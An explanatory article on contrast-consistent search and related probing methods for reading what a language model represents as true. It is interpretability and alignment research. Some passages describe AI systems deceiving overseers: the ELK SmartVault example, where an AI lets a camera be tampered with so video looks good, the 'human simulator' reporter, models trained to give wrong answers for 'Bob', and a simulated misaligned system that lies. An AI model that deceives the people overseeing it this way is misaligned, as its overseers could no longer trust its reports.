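# Contrast-pair probing for truth: can it single out one direction?

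## Probes, contrast pairs and the search for what a model knows

Contrast-pair probing uses the numbers inside a language model to work out which of two opposite answers to a question the model represents as true. A researcher writes out each yes-no question twice, once with the answer "Yes" and once with "No", runs both texts through the model, and searches the numbers inside it for a pattern that separates true answers from false ones. The search uses no list of correct answers. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) introduced the technique and reported that it often answered questions more accurately than the models' own outputs did.

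Other researchers soon asked which pattern the search had found. Truth separates the two texts of a pair, but other properties may too, such as whether a typical person would agree with the answer. If several patterns fit equally well, a good score on ordinary test questions does not show which one the search found, and the technique is much less useful for questions that people cannot answer.

### Activations and linear probes

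A language model splits its input into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a vector of numbers, called an activation, for every token. Researchers often use the last token's activation to represent a whole statement. In large models this vector has thousands of entries, and a single entry may not mean anything by itself.

A linear probe scores an activation by multiplying each entry by a weight and adding up the products, then compares the score with a threshold. The weights form a direction, and the score measures how far the activation lies along it. In a toy model whose activations have three entries, a probe might have the direction (2, 1, 0.5) and a threshold of zero. A text with the activation (0.5, −1, 2) gets the score 1 − 1 + 1 = 1, so the probe classes it as true. A text with the activation (−0.5, 1, −1) gets −1 + 1 −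 0.5 = −0.5, so the probe classes it as false. Many probes then convert the score into a probability with the sigmoid function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The two scores here become about 0.73 and 0.38. In symbols, p = σ(θ·φ + b), where φ is the activation, θ the direction, b a constant that shifts the threshold and σ the sigmoid.

In the toy example, the direction (1, 0, 0), which uses only the first entry, gives the same two verdicts as the original direction. So does (0, −1, 0), which uses only the second entry and reverses its sign. But for a third text with the activation (1, 0.5, −3), the original direction and (1, 0, 0) give a verdict of true, while (0, −1, 0) gives false. Two probes can therefore agree on every text a researcher has tried and still disagree on the next one.

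The idea of the probe comes from work on image recognition. In *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, Alain and Bengio (2016) fitted a separate linear classifier to each of many layers of a trained network. They compared these probes to thermometers because a probe takes a reading without changing the network. In ResNet-50, a network that sorts photographs into categories, the probes' error on held-out images fell from 94 per cent after the first block of layers to 31 per cent after the last. A later layer cannot contain more information about the photograph than the layer that feeds it. The error falls because the network gradually rearranges the information so that a flat boundary can better separate the categories.

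The same work warns against reading too much into a good score. In a small network for recognising handwritten digits, the probes' error dropped from 8 to 2 per cent across untrained layers, because even random transformations can make data easier to separate. Some of a probe's success may thus come from fitting the probe. *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (2026) cites Hewitt and Liang (2019) for the point that high accuracy alone is weak evidence that a model represents the property being probed.

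The expectation that truth lies along a direction usually rests on the linear representation hypothesis. *Correctness Is a Direction* (2026) summarises this as the claim that features for semantic concepts are approximately linear in structure, as well as recoverable by linear methods. For truth, the evidence is mixed. Probes fitted to labelled true and false statements have failed even on negated sentences, a finding that *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) credits to Levinstein and Herrmann. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) found that truth probes generalise markedly worse when a task takes a few more steps to work out. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) proposes that one model contains directions of varying generality, some valid across all subjects and others confined to one. If so, there may be no single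 truth direction to find.

Papers in this literature often measure a probe's success by accuracy or AUROC. Accuracy is the share of questions that the probe answers correctly. When half the correct answers are "Yes", guessing gives an accuracy of about 50 per cent. AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a randomly chosen true text gets a higher score than a randomly chosen false one. Suppose two true texts score 3 and 1, and two false texts score 2 and 0. The true text scores higher in three of the four possible pairings, so the AUROC is 0.75. Accuracy on the same scores depends on the threshold. It is 75 per cent with a threshold of 0.5 and 50 per cent with a threshold of 1.5. AUROC needs no threshold and depends only on the order of the scores. A value of 0.5 is chance, and a value well below 0.5 means that the probe distinguishes true texts from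 false ones but tends to give the false ones higher scores.

### Why outputs and human labels fall short

According to Burns and colleagues, asking a model directly may not reveal what it knows. A model trained to imitate human writing may learn to repeat common misconceptions. If it is instead rewarded for text that human raters approve of, it may still learn to produce falsehoods that the raters cannot detect. In both cases the model may represent the truth internally, since truth is useful for many tasks, but output something false. Because the problem comes from the training objective, the researchers expect that larger models alone will not solve it.

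"Knowledge" here means real-world information that a model encodes in its weights. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) use the word as shorthand for this in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, and leave aside the philosophical dispute over whether language models believe anything.

Researchers can deliberately create a gap between a model's output and what its activations represent. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) trained models to answer correctly when the name "Alice" appeared in the prompt and to make systematic errors when the name was "Bob". On addition problems, for example, they rewarded the model in the "Bob" setting for endorsing sums whose first digit was one too high. A linear probe fitted with correct labels still recovered the correct answers from the activations, with an AUROC of about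 0.862 on Bob's prompts and 0.867 on Alice's. This shows that a probe can read a better answer from a model's activations than the model gives, but the errors were artificial and fairly regular, so the figures can't be used to estimate the size of the gap in ordinary models.

That probe, however, needed correct labels, and Farquhar and colleagues see two obstacles to supplying them. The practical one is that people cannot label the answers to questions that a model handles better than they do. The conceptual one is that a label records what the labeller knows, or what the labeller thinks the model knows, and there is no well-defined way to establish what the model itself knows.

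If the labellers share a mistaken belief, their labels mark the mistake as true, and the probe that matches the labels best is one that tracks human opinion. Discarding every question on which people might err helps less than one would hope, because truth and human opinion coincide on the remaining questions and the labels fit both. The other option is easy-to-hard generalisation, which means training the probe on easy questions with reliable labels and hoping that it also works on hard questions that lack such labels.

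### Eliciting latent knowledge

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) turned this worry into a research problem in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report from the Alignment Research Center. They imagine the SmartVault, a building full of sensors and actuators that guards a diamond. An AI system predicts what the vault's camera will show after each possible sequence of actions, then carries out a sequence whose predicted video looks good to people. Some sequences protect the diamond, but others let a thief replace it with a fake or tamper with the camera, and the video looks just as good. A model that predicts the video correctly in those cases must somehow take the thief's actions into account, and the research problem is to extract that information from the model.

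The obvious approach is to train a second part of the model, which the report calls the reporter, to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still in the room. The reporter has access to the predictor's internal computation. People supply the training answers for simple scenes that they fully understand. Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that could come out of this training:

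- The direct translator takes what the predictor has worked out about the room and puts it into human terms. It answers that the diamond is gone when the predictor represents it as gone.
- The human simulator works out what a person would believe after watching the video, and gives that as the answer.

On scenes that people understand, the human simulator and the direct translator give the same answers, so they have the same training loss, the number that training reduces. Their answers differ only when tampering would fool a human observer, which is exactly when the vault's owner needs the correct answer. Labeling errors favor the human simulator. If a person mislabels a scene, the human simulator reproduces the error and gets a low loss, while the direct translator gets a higher loss for answering correctly.

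The report then proposes several repairs, including penalties for complexity and computation time, and gives a counterexample to each. One repair, directly relevant to contrast pairs, penalises reporters whose answers to different inputs are inconsistent with each other, on the theory that false answers are hard to keep consistent. Christiano and colleagues suspect that some dishonest strategy would always pass such checks, because otherwise consistency alone would be enough to determine the truth. They call this argument far from conclusive, and leave open that under some check, honest answers might take much less computation than consistent false ones.

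Their standard was also severe, since a single plausible case of failure was enough to reject a proposal. A year later, Burns and colleagues treated the same problem as an empirical one and worked on it using existing models. That difference explains some of the later disagreement, because a method can fail the worst-case standard and still work on every model anyone has tested.

### Contrast pairs

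A contrast pair replaces the missing labels with a fact of logic. Start from the question "Are cats mammals?" and write two texts:

- "Are cats mammals? Yes"
- "Are cats mammals? No"

A contrast pair consists of two texts that give opposite answers to the same question. The answers can be "Yes" and "No", or other opposite labels, such as "Positive" and "Negative" for the tone of a film review. Exactly one of the two is right, and a researcher can know this without knowing which one. This holds even for a question that no human can answer, provided that it has a definite answer. The researcher runs both texts through the model, records an activation for each, and repeats this for hundreds of questions.

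The two activations differ for at least two reasons. The texts end in different words, and one text is true while the other is false. To weaken the influence of the final word, Burns and colleagues normalise the activations. They subtract the average activation of all the "Yes" texts from the activation of each one, then do the same with the "No" texts. Comparing the two texts in a pair largely cancels what they share, such as their subject matter. Burns and colleagues hoped that the main remaining difference would be truth. Contrast-consistent search, their principal method, looks for this difference by training a probe to give the two texts in each pair confident and opposite probabilities.

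The approach assumes that the model can judge whether an answer is true and that it does so while processing the text. Burns and colleagues concede that it is unclear when both conditions hold. A search of this kind also sorts the answers into two groups without determining which group is the true one, a gap known as the sign ambiguity. Labels are used only at the end, to make that choice. In their evaluations, Burns and colleagues scored both assignments against the correct answers and kept the better one. Mallen and colleagues reverse a probe when its AUROC on labelled examples falls below 0.5.

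A harder problem is the rival feature, a property other than truth that also flips between the two texts in a pair. Suppose a prompt mentions a character who thinks cats are reptiles. Exactly one of the two texts agrees with the character, just as exactly one is true.

### What "unique" can mean

People who dispute whether contrast pairs single out truth often have different claims in mind. In statistics, a quantity is identifiable if the data and the assumptions admit only one solution, ignoring differences that do not matter. Here, two directions that give the same answer to every question count as one solution. The question is then whether more than one candidate remains, where a candidate is a classifier of questions that meets the method's criteria and so might be the model's representation of truth. Four claims about these candidates need separate support.

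- **The loss has many solutions.** Many different sets of answers satisfy the training criterion equally well. This concerns the formula alone, and pencil and paper can settle it.
- **A linear probe can reach them.** A probe has to produce its answers from a weighted sum of the activation's entries, so a set of answers may satisfy the formula and still lie beyond any linear probe. Whether it does depends on the model, the layer and the number of questions.
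- **Training does reach them.** Among the answers that a probe could give, an actual training run arrives at one. The outcome may depend on the starting weights, the wording of the prompt, and how strongly each feature shows in the activations.
- **No further test could choose among them.** Every additional constraint, label or experiment would leave truth tied with some rival. This is by far the strongest of the four.

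None of these claims follows from the one before it. A loss with countless solutions would not be a problem if truth were the only one a linear probe could express. Even if a probe could express many other solutions, training might still settle on truth every time. And if a run settles on another solution, the experimenter may only need a better criterion.

The evidence since 2022 bears on different claims. Farquhar and colleagues proved a result about the loss, but they state that it does not establish that a probe can express the rival answers or that training finds them. They tested whether training finds them in experiments with planted words and opinions, which bear on the models and prompts they used. Their case against future methods is, as they acknowledge, speculation. They expect powerful models to represent the beliefs of many people and groups, and they expect those representations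 to pass any consistency check that the model's own knowledge would pass. No theorem about one loss function could prove this, because a new method may use information that the old loss left out.

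## Contrast-consistent search and the claim that few features behave like truth

A statement and its negation cannot both be true, so any feature of a model's activations that represents truth should switch when the answer in a text changes from "Yes" to "No". Burns and colleagues built contrast-consistent search (CCS) on this requirement, which they thought "few other features in a language model are likely to satisfy". If they were right, a search for features that switch should find those that represent truth and few others, without using labels.

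The requirement excludes many features, because a question's topic, length and language are the same in both texts of a pair. A probe that responded to texts about animals would give "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No" the same high probability, and CCS would penalise it. Whether the requirement excludes enough depends on which other features switch between the two texts, and on how CCS selects among them.

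### From two texts to two probabilities

The researcher writes the contrast pairs, runs both texts of each pair through the model and records the activation of the last token, usually in the last layer. Some models have an encoder, which reads the input, and a decoder, which writes the output. Burns and colleagues tried both parts of these models and kept whichever generally gave the lower training loss.

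The method then normalises the activations by subtracting each group's mean, so the activation φ(x⁺) of a "Yes" text becomes φ(x⁺) − μ⁺ and the activation φ(x⁻) of a "No" text becomes φ(x⁻) − μ⁻. Burns and colleagues also rescaled the activations, but they consider that step inessential.

Suppose one entry of the activation is 5 for texts ending in "Yes" and −5 for texts ending in "No", plus 1 if the text is true and minus 1 if it is false. The "Yes" texts then have values of 6 and 4, and the "No" texts have values of −4 and −6, so the value depends mostly on the final word. If half the correct answers are "Yes", the means of the two groups are 5 and −5. Subtracting each group's mean from its values leaves 1 for true texts and −1 for false ones.

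The toy example depends on that even split. If 90 per cent of the correct answers were "Yes", the mean of the "Yes" texts would be 5.8, and subtracting it would turn a true "Yes" text into 0.2 and a false one into −1.8. The subtraction would remove part of the truth signal along with the effect of the final word, and the variance that truth contributes to the differences between paired texts would fall to 36 per cent of its value in the balanced case. Burns and colleagues balanced the labels in their datasets. Someone using the method on questions without known answers could not check the balance, though reversing the wording of a random half of the questions would help balance the answers.

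Huben, an early critic of the method, made the related point that subtracting a mean removes only the constant part of a feature. Suppose a feature is 1 when a text ends in "Yes" and −1 when it ends in "No", but has the wrong sign in 10 per cent of texts. After normalisation, a typical "Yes" text has the value 0.2 and a typical "No" text −0.2, so the sign still matches the final word in 90 per cent of texts. A probe with a large enough weight on this feature would give confident and opposite probabilities on most pairs, and would answer "Yes" to most questions. Burns replied that in practice the method seemed to work and did not seem to find oddities of this kind. His reply concerns the models he tried and does not refute Huben's point about the procedure.

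The probe is the sigmoid probe described earlier, p(x) = σ(θ·φ̃(x) + b), where φ̃ is the normalised activation. For each pair, it gives the probability p(x⁺) that the "Yes" text is true and the probability p(x⁻) that the "No" text is true.

### The two losses

Training adjusts θ and b to reduce the sum of two penalties, averaged over all pairs:

- Consistency loss: [p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]²
- Confidence loss: min{p(x⁺), p(x⁻)}²

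The consistency loss is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe could achieve that by giving every text a probability of 0.5, which answers nothing. The confidence loss penalises this, because it is zero only when at least one of the two probabilities is zero. It has a loophole of its own, since a probe could reject both texts of every pair. Together the two penalties close both loopholes, as a few cases show:

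| p("Yes" text) | p("No" text) | Consistency loss | Confidence loss | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Burns and colleagues interpret the confidence loss as a second law of logic, the law of excluded middle, under which every statement is either true or false. *Comparing Optimization Targets for Contrast-Consistent Search* (2023) describes it more modestly, as a term that discourages the useless answer of 0.5. In later comments on other researchers' work, Burns agreed that this term did not seem to be quite the right one. The term also favors low probabilities. If a probe cannot distinguish the two texts and gives both the same probability, its total loss is lowest at 0.4, where it is 0.20, rather than at 0.5. Farquhar and colleagues call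 this bias unmotivated and use a symmetrical version of the loss in their experiments.

The last row of the table is more troubling. A probe that gave every pair the probabilities 1 and 0 would have zero loss, yet it would answer "Yes" to every question. The formula doesn't prevent this, but normalisation is meant to, by removing the information that such a probe would need. Farquhar and colleagues later proved that any set of yes-no answers can attain the lowest loss, so the case for CCS must rest on what the activations contain and which probe the training finds.

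Each training run starts from a random direction and makes 1,000 passes over the data. Burns and colleagues ran the training ten times and kept the probe with the lowest loss. This choice uses no labels, but it assumes that a lower loss means a better approximation to truth. If another feature separates the pairs more cleanly than truth does, the ten restarts make the method more likely to select that feature.

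The trained probe answers a question by averaging its two estimates of the probability that the answer is "Yes", p(x⁺) and 1 − p(x⁻). For the pair with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2, the average is (0.9 + 0.8)/2 = 0.85. Questions with an average above 0.5 go into one group, and those with an average below 0.5 go into the other.

### A simpler search: the PCA probe

Burns and colleagues also tried a method that doesn't use probabilities. For each pair, they subtracted the normalised activation of the "No" text from that of the "Yes" text. They then used principal component analysis (PCA) to find the direction along which these differences vary most, and split the questions into two groups by whether their difference had a positive or negative score along it.

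Burns and colleagues expected truth to account for much of the variation in the differences, but PCA selects the direction along which the differences vary most. Suppose truth contributes 3 or −3 to the differences along one axis, and agreement with a character's opinion contributes 5 or −5 along another. Truth then has a variance of 9 and the opinion 25, so PCA returns the opinion axis. If the opinion contributed only 1 or −1, PCA would return the truth axis. The PCA probe therefore depends explicitly on salience, which is how strongly a feature shows in the activations.

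In the original experiments, the PCA probe averaged 70.1 per cent accuracy, compared with 71.2 for CCS, and Burns and colleagues took this as evidence that truth is often a salient feature. They also saw a weakness in the PCA probe. A network could double the scale of the information along a direction and halve it again in the next layer, which would change the variance but not the model's behaviour. Their third method therefore looked for a direction along which the differences form two tight clusters, regardless of scale. It averaged 70.2 per cent.

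### Which group is the true one?

In the table of losses, the probabilities 0.9 and 0.2 have the same total loss as 0.2 and 0.9. This holds for every pair, because swapping the values changes neither their sum nor their minimum. A probe that detects truth perfectly therefore has the same loss as one that detects falsehood perfectly. The PCA probe has the same sign ambiguity, because a direction and its opposite account for equal variation.

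In their evaluation, Burns and colleagues kept whichever labelling scored better. This rule adds little to the score of a probe that guesses. On 400 test questions, the usual number in these experiments, guessing would average about 52 per cent with this rule. The rule matters more for a probe that follows something systematically wrong. If a probe tracked an opinion that was mistaken on 80 per cent of the questions, the rule would reverse its answers and credit it with 80 per cent accuracy.

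In practice, a few labels would be enough to determine the sign. If a probe is right 71 per cent of the time and its errors are independent, a majority vote over 25 labelled questions picks the correct sign about 99 per cent of the time. Burns and colleagues wanted to show that even these labels were unnecessary in principle, and they outline how in an appendix.

Suppose CCS puts "Cats are mammals" in group A and "22 + 59 = 237" in group B. One statement is true and the other false, but CCS cannot determine which. The conjunction "Cats are mammals and 22 + 59 = 237" must be false either way, so if the probe puts it in group B, then B is the false group. Joining the two statements with "or" gives a second check, because the result must be true.

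The trick works because swapping true and false everywhere changes how "and" behaves but not how negation behaves. After the swap, a statement and its negation are still opposites, but a conjunction counts as true when either part does, as "or" would, instead of only when both do.

*Surely You're Lying, Mr. Model*, a 2023 workshop paper by Bashkansky, Loughridge and Tang, used this kind of conjunctive logic to make CCS fully unsupervised. Burns had doubts at the time about how well such constraints would work, because he worried that the available models handled "and" and "or" too badly for a linear probe to read off the truth of a compound statement.

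*CCS on compound sentences* tested CCS probes on the 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 and Llama 3, using TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions designed around common misconceptions. Each prompt contained a single proposed answer, a claim that two answers were both correct (a conjunction), or two answers joined with "or" (a disjunction). In Llama 3, probes trained on single answers were right on 75.9 per cent of single answers, 75.0 per cent of conjunctions and 61.0 per cent of disjunctions. The figures for Llama 2 were similar, and probes with random weights scored between 55 and 66 per cent across the two models. The author suspects that the probes did poorly on disjunctions because "or" can mean either "one or both" or "only one".

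Probes trained with labels scored about 97 per cent on both kinds of compound, so in these models a linear probe could find the information, but the label-free search didn't make full use of it. The 75 per cent for conjunctions is encouraging for the proposed cure but doesn't show that it works, because the cure uses only conjunctions of one true and one false statement. On a balanced test set, a probe could reach 75 per cent by recognising every correct conjunction and guessing on the rest, and such a probe would be useless for choosing the sign.

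Even a perfect fix would not rule out other features that behave like truth, such as a person's opinions. Someone who thinks cats are reptiles and knows that 22 + 59 is not 237 will reject the claim "cats are reptiles and 22 + 59 = 237", so their opinions follow the rule for "and" just as truth does.

### What the 2022 experiments found

Burns and colleagues tested six models from 2019 to 2021 on ten datasets. The tasks included judging the tone of reviews, sorting texts by topic, picking the more plausible end to a story and answering general yes-no questions. They used 1,000 examples from most datasets, with 60 per cent for training and 40 per cent for testing. Each dataset had about nine prompts.

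The main comparison was with zero-shot answering, in which the model gets the question without worked examples and its answer is the label it gives the higher probability. Many models favour one label regardless of the question. Burns and colleagues therefore calibrated the outputs by shifting the threshold until the answers were split evenly between the two labels, which raised average accuracy from 62.8 to 67.2 per cent. They used logistic regression, a probe trained with the correct labels, as an upper limit.

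| Model | Calibrated zero-shot | CCS | Labelled probe |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RoBERTa | 64.3 | 62.1 | 79.8 |
| DeBERTa | 76.3 | 78.5 | 86.1 |
| GPT-J | 56.0 | 61.7 | 78.1 |
| T5 | 58.8 | 71.5 | 84.6 |
| UnifiedQA | 80.4 | 82.1 | 89.8 |
| Mean of these five | 67.2 | 71.2 | 83.7 |
| T0 | 90.5 | 77.6 | 90.5 |

The averages leave out T0 because its developers had trained it on nine of the ten datasets. For the other five models, CCS gained four points on average, closing about a quarter of the gap to the labelled probe. Without T5, the average gain would be a little under two points. Accuracy also varied less across prompt wordings for CCS than for the models' calibrated zero-shot outputs, with standard deviations of 3.2 and 6.1 points.

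A gain of this size was still surprising, because a search without labels might have done no better than chance. But it does not show that the probe had found the model's own representation of what is true. The datasets' answer keys are human labels too, so a probe for "what people would call true" would have scored just as well.

Burns and colleagues tried several ways to find out what the probe was detecting. In one, they put absurd questions and answers before each question, including the claim that the 1992 Olympics took place on the moon. They hoped that the model would imitate the errors while continuing to represent the truth. The added text had little effect on most models, but UnifiedQA's zero-shot accuracy fell from 80.4 to 70.9 per cent, while CCS's accuracy rose slightly, from 82.1 to 83.8 per cent.

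This looks like a model that gives wrong answers while its activations still hold the right ones. But Burns and colleagues also found that a prefix of correct answers had much the same effect, so the model may have done worse because the input was unusual, not because it was copying falsehoods. The result also depended on where they read the activations. CCS remained accurate on UnifiedQA's encoder, but on the decoder, which is closer to the output, its accuracy fell from 81.0 to 73.5 per cent, nearly as large a drop as in the model's own answers.

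Another test used a version of DeBERTa trained only to fill in masked words. Burns and colleagues placed the proposed label in the middle of the text, so the model's output at the final token had no obvious connection with the question. CCS scored 93.7 per cent on product reviews, while a method based on the outputs scored 71.6 per cent. This is better evidence that CCS can find information that is hard to get from the outputs, although the task was only to judge whether a review was positive.

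They also trained probes on one dataset and tested them on the others. Probes trained on Amazon reviews averaged 71.8 per cent, slightly more than probes trained and tested on the same dataset. A probe that had only learned which of two labels was more often correct could not have done this, because the labels differ from task to task. But transfer does not distinguish truth from human opinion either, since people have opinions about both reviews and story endings.

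### How many features could pass for truth?

The results are thus consistent with more than one feature, so the case for CCS depends on the claim that few features switch under negation. In December 2022, Burns defended a version of this claim that also covered future models far more knowledgeable than people. He guessed that models at the time had one truth-like feature, roughly "what a human would say is true". A much more capable model might also have a feature for what the model itself takes to be true, and perhaps another for what a misaligned AI system would say.

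He expected the list of truth-like features to stay short because models learn to represent what is useful. When a model processes an arbitrary question and answer, it may help to work out whether the answer is correct and whether people would accept it. It rarely helps to work out whether Bill Gates would accept it, unless the prompt mentions him.

Burns then proposed listing the candidates and picking out the right one. Once CCS has found one probe, a second search can find another with a low loss whose answers do not correlate with those of the first, and so on. If the model's own belief is on the list, the remaining task is to identify it. He measured this task by the bits of information needed, each of which halves the list. One to three bits would be enough for two to eight candidates, and he thought that even ten bits, enough for 1,024, would not make the problem very different.

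To separate the model's belief from human opinion, Burns suggested using questions that only the model can answer. On these, a feature for what people would say should give a probability near 50 per cent, while the model's own belief should be confident. Distinguishing the model's beliefs from the answers of a simulated misaligned system would take a different test. The simulated system lies exactly where its answers differ from the model's beliefs, and Burns conjectured that it must keep track of its lies. If so, a probe should predict these disagreements more easily from the activations that produce the simulated answers than from those that produce the honest ones.

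A feature that represents people's opinions can pass the first of these tests, because people are often confident when they are wrong. High confidence in a probe's output is also not good evidence that the model is confident, because training can enlarge the probe's weights until a slight leaning looks like certainty. For example, a score of 0.1 gives a probability of about 0.52, but with weights 50 times as large, the same activation gives more than 0.99.

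Huben objected to the premise that few features behave like truth. He argued that GPT models are good at playing roles, so they must capture much of the variety of human viewpoints. Instead of Burns's three features there might be hundreds, perhaps one for each political outlook combined with superhuman knowledge. These would disagree in complicated, overlapping ways, and the majority might be wrong. Huben allowed that the model's own knowledge might give a stronger signal than the rest, but he wanted to see an experiment that showed it.

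He also mentioned the error rate of 29 per cent, which makes the listing harder than the count of bits suggests. Two probes for the same feature, each wrong on a random 29 per cent of questions, would disagree on about 41 per cent. A researcher who found two such probes could not tell whether the model contained two sets of beliefs or one set that both probes measure inaccurately.

A year later, Farquhar and colleagues rejected Burns's proposal for reasons close to Huben's. Language models can represent many features, and a model that predicts text from the internet would benefit from representing the beliefs of political groups, cultures, famous people and believers in various superstitions.

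Their own experiments gave them some support, since probes sometimes followed the opinion of Alice, a character they had written into the prompt. But they acknowledge another explanation for one of these results. The prompt said that Alice thought a review was "positive" or "negative", and the text ended in one of the same two words, so the probe may have detected only whether the words matched. If so, the result would be weaker evidence that models represent other people's beliefs. It would still be a problem for CCS, because whether the words match also changes when the final word changes.

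Both sides argue from what is useful to a model, but in different situations. Burns asks what helps with one arbitrary question, Farquhar and colleagues consider what helps across the whole internet, and Huben considers what a model can do when a prompt calls for a role. A model might be able to work out what the members of any political party believe, yet do so only when the text gives it a reason to. In that case Huben and Farquhar's group would be right about the model's abilities, and Burns could still be right about the activations that a probe reads on a plain question about cats. His proposal also requires the model to represent its own belief about questions that no human can answer. Burns considered this likely, but he said that the 2022 results gave no evidence for it.

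To decide between them, a researcher would have to count candidates as separate only if they give different answers. Burns insisted on this when other researchers reported many separate directions of similar accuracy. He wrote that the 2022 paper had never claimed to find a uniquely good direction, and that if true and false texts form two well-separated clusters, many different boundaries will separate them in the same way.

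A direct test would use prompts that mention no character or group, and questions that particular groups are known to get wrong. The researcher would train one probe with the correct answers as labels, and one for each group with that group's answers as labels. If the group probes also succeeded on new questions, including ones the group gets wrong, the activations would contain the rival features that Huben predicted. If they succeeded only after the prompt had mentioned the group, that would favour Burns. The researcher could then run CCS on the same activations, without labels, to see which of the available features it picks.

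## Re-analyses that found many directions of similar accuracy

Burns made his point about counting candidates in reply to an experiment by Fabien Roger. In *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find*, Roger (2023) asked whether the direction that CCS returns is the only one that works, and found at least 20 that work about equally well. Whether this is a problem for CCS depends on how often the 20 probes give the same answers, which he did not report.

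### Twenty probes at right angles

Roger used two of the models from the 2022 paper: UnifiedQA, which was trained to answer questions, and GPT-J, which was trained only to predict the next token. He kept the datasets on which a probe trained with labels reached at least 90 per cent accuracy, and repeated every experiment with ten random seeds.

Roger first trained a single CCS probe on all of a model's datasets together. It did about as well as separate probes for each dataset, so CCS was not picking up a different quirk in each one. He then trained a second probe whose direction had to be orthogonal (at right angles) to the first, a third orthogonal to both, and so on. He calls this procedure Recursive CCS, and the idea came from Nora Belrose. On UnifiedQA, the first probe scored 92 per cent and the second 91. Average accuracy fell only slightly over the first 20 probes.

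Training on labels does not single out one direction either. Roger notes that logistic regression trained on the correct answers seems about as "leaky", meaning that one can remove the direction it finds and still train another good probe on what is left.

He also scored untrained probes with random weights. On some of the easier datasets they averaged 75 per cent. Keeping the better of the two labellings explains only a couple of the percentage points above chance. The rest means that the right answer strongly affects the activations. As a rough calculation, if the right answer shifts the paired differences along one axis and the other variation spreads over many axes, a random direction has an average accuracy of 1/2 + arctan(r)/π, where r² is the variance due to the right answer divided by all other variance. An average of 75 per cent requires r = 1, so the right answer would account for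 half of all the variation.

Roger concluded that future work should compare its probes with random ones, because 50 per cent accuracy is too easy a baseline. Burns agreed, but objected to the claim that CCS does not beat random probes by a "huge margin", since raising accuracy from 75 to 95 per cent cuts the number of errors to a fifth.

### Many directions or many candidates?

Probes along two orthogonal directions can give identical answers or quite different ones. Suppose two such probes answer the same ten questions. The table gives two possible sets of answers for the second probe (Y for "Yes", N for "No").

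| Question | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | Right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correct answer | Y | N | Y | N | Y | N | Y | N | Y | N | |
| First probe | Y | N | Y | N | Y | N | Y | N | N | Y | 8 |
| Second probe, 10 of 10 shared | Y | N | Y | N | Y | N | Y | N | N | Y | 8 |
| Second probe, 5 of 10 shared | Y | N | Y | N | Y | Y | N | Y | Y | N | 7 |

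If the two probes give the same answers to all ten questions, they make the same mistakes, so the second direction is redundant and nobody needs to choose between them. If they share only five answers, the directions are different candidates, even though the probes have almost the same accuracy. The probes then disagree on half the questions, and someone who wants to know the answer to one of these, such as question 6, has to decide which probe to trust.

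Orthogonal probes can rely on the same information, as a reader of Roger's post showed with a simple model. Roger had written that they use "completely different information". Suppose every entry of an activation carries the same signal plus a little noise of its own. Take one question whose paired difference is (3.1, 2.9) and another whose difference is (−2.8, −3.2). The directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) are orthogonal, but both give "Yes" for the first question and "No" for the second. These answers can still be recovered after the first entry is deleted, because the second carries the same signal. With a thousand such entries, there would be a thousand orthogonal probes, all detecting the same candidate signal.

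The same model explains another of Roger's results. He took the difference between the average activations of true and false texts, and removed the component of the activations along this direction. The accuracy of both CCS and labelled probes then dropped to about 50 per cent. In the example, the corresponding direction is (1, 1). Removing it leaves (0.1, −0.1) for the first question and (0.2, −0.2) for the second, so the two questions no longer have opposite signs in either coordinate.

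Burns took this result as a sign that there is "functionally one truth-like feature" in the activations.

The result is weaker evidence than that, because removing the average difference would also disable two different candidates. Suppose two features each match the right answer on 90 per cent of questions and make independent errors. The removal leaves only the gap between them. That gap is zero where they agree, and where they disagree, each is right half the time, so a probe on what remains does no better than chance. Another reader suspected that the result was more about linear algebra than about language models, and Roger agreed that nothing in it was specific to neural networks.

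Settling the matter requires comparing the probes' answers, and Roger reports no such comparison, but his accuracies limit how much the probes can disagree. His first two UnifiedQA probes were wrong on 8 and 9 per cent of questions, so they disagreed on at most 17 per cent and shared between 83 and 99 per cent of their answers. This rules out anything like the five-in-ten case for these two probes on these questions. It fits well with the probes being redundant copies, but does not show that the copies are exact.

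In *Comparing Optimization Targets for Contrast-Consistent Search* (2023), Fry and colleagues measured 95.5 per cent accuracy for CCS and 95.0 per cent for the PCA probe on film reviews, using activations from DeBERTa. The two directions had an average cosine similarity of about 0.06, where 1 means the same direction and 0 a right angle. Because the probes were wrong on only 4.5 and 5.0 per cent of the reviews, they must agree on at least 90.5 per cent. Nearly perpendicular directions can therefore give nearly the same answers in a real model. Fry and colleagues left measuring the agreement directly to future work.

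All these limits come from questions with known answers, so two probes that agree on film reviews could still give different answers to questions that well-informed people get wrong.

The number of bits needed to pick out the right candidate also depends on whether the directions give different answers. Burns had thought that a few bits would be enough. Roger put the number at 20 or more, because combinations of his 20 directions often work too, and including or leaving out each one gives about a million combinations. He based the claim about combinations on earlier experiments that he did not include in the post. But if a million directions all give the same answers, choosing between them takes no bits. Farquhar and colleagues cite Roger as showing "more than one knowledge-like classifier". That is correct if classifiers with different weights count as different, but unproven if they must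 also give different answers.

Roger found that ten training runs with different seeds reached roughly the same direction, at least on datasets where the probes were accurate. Fry and colleagues measured an average cosine similarity of 0.78 between CCS probes, but only 0.53 for GPT-Neo, which predicts the next token, as GPT-J does. EleutherAI, a research group that developed a successor to CCS, describes CCS as highly variable across runs, datasets and models.

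### High accuracy with a poor loss

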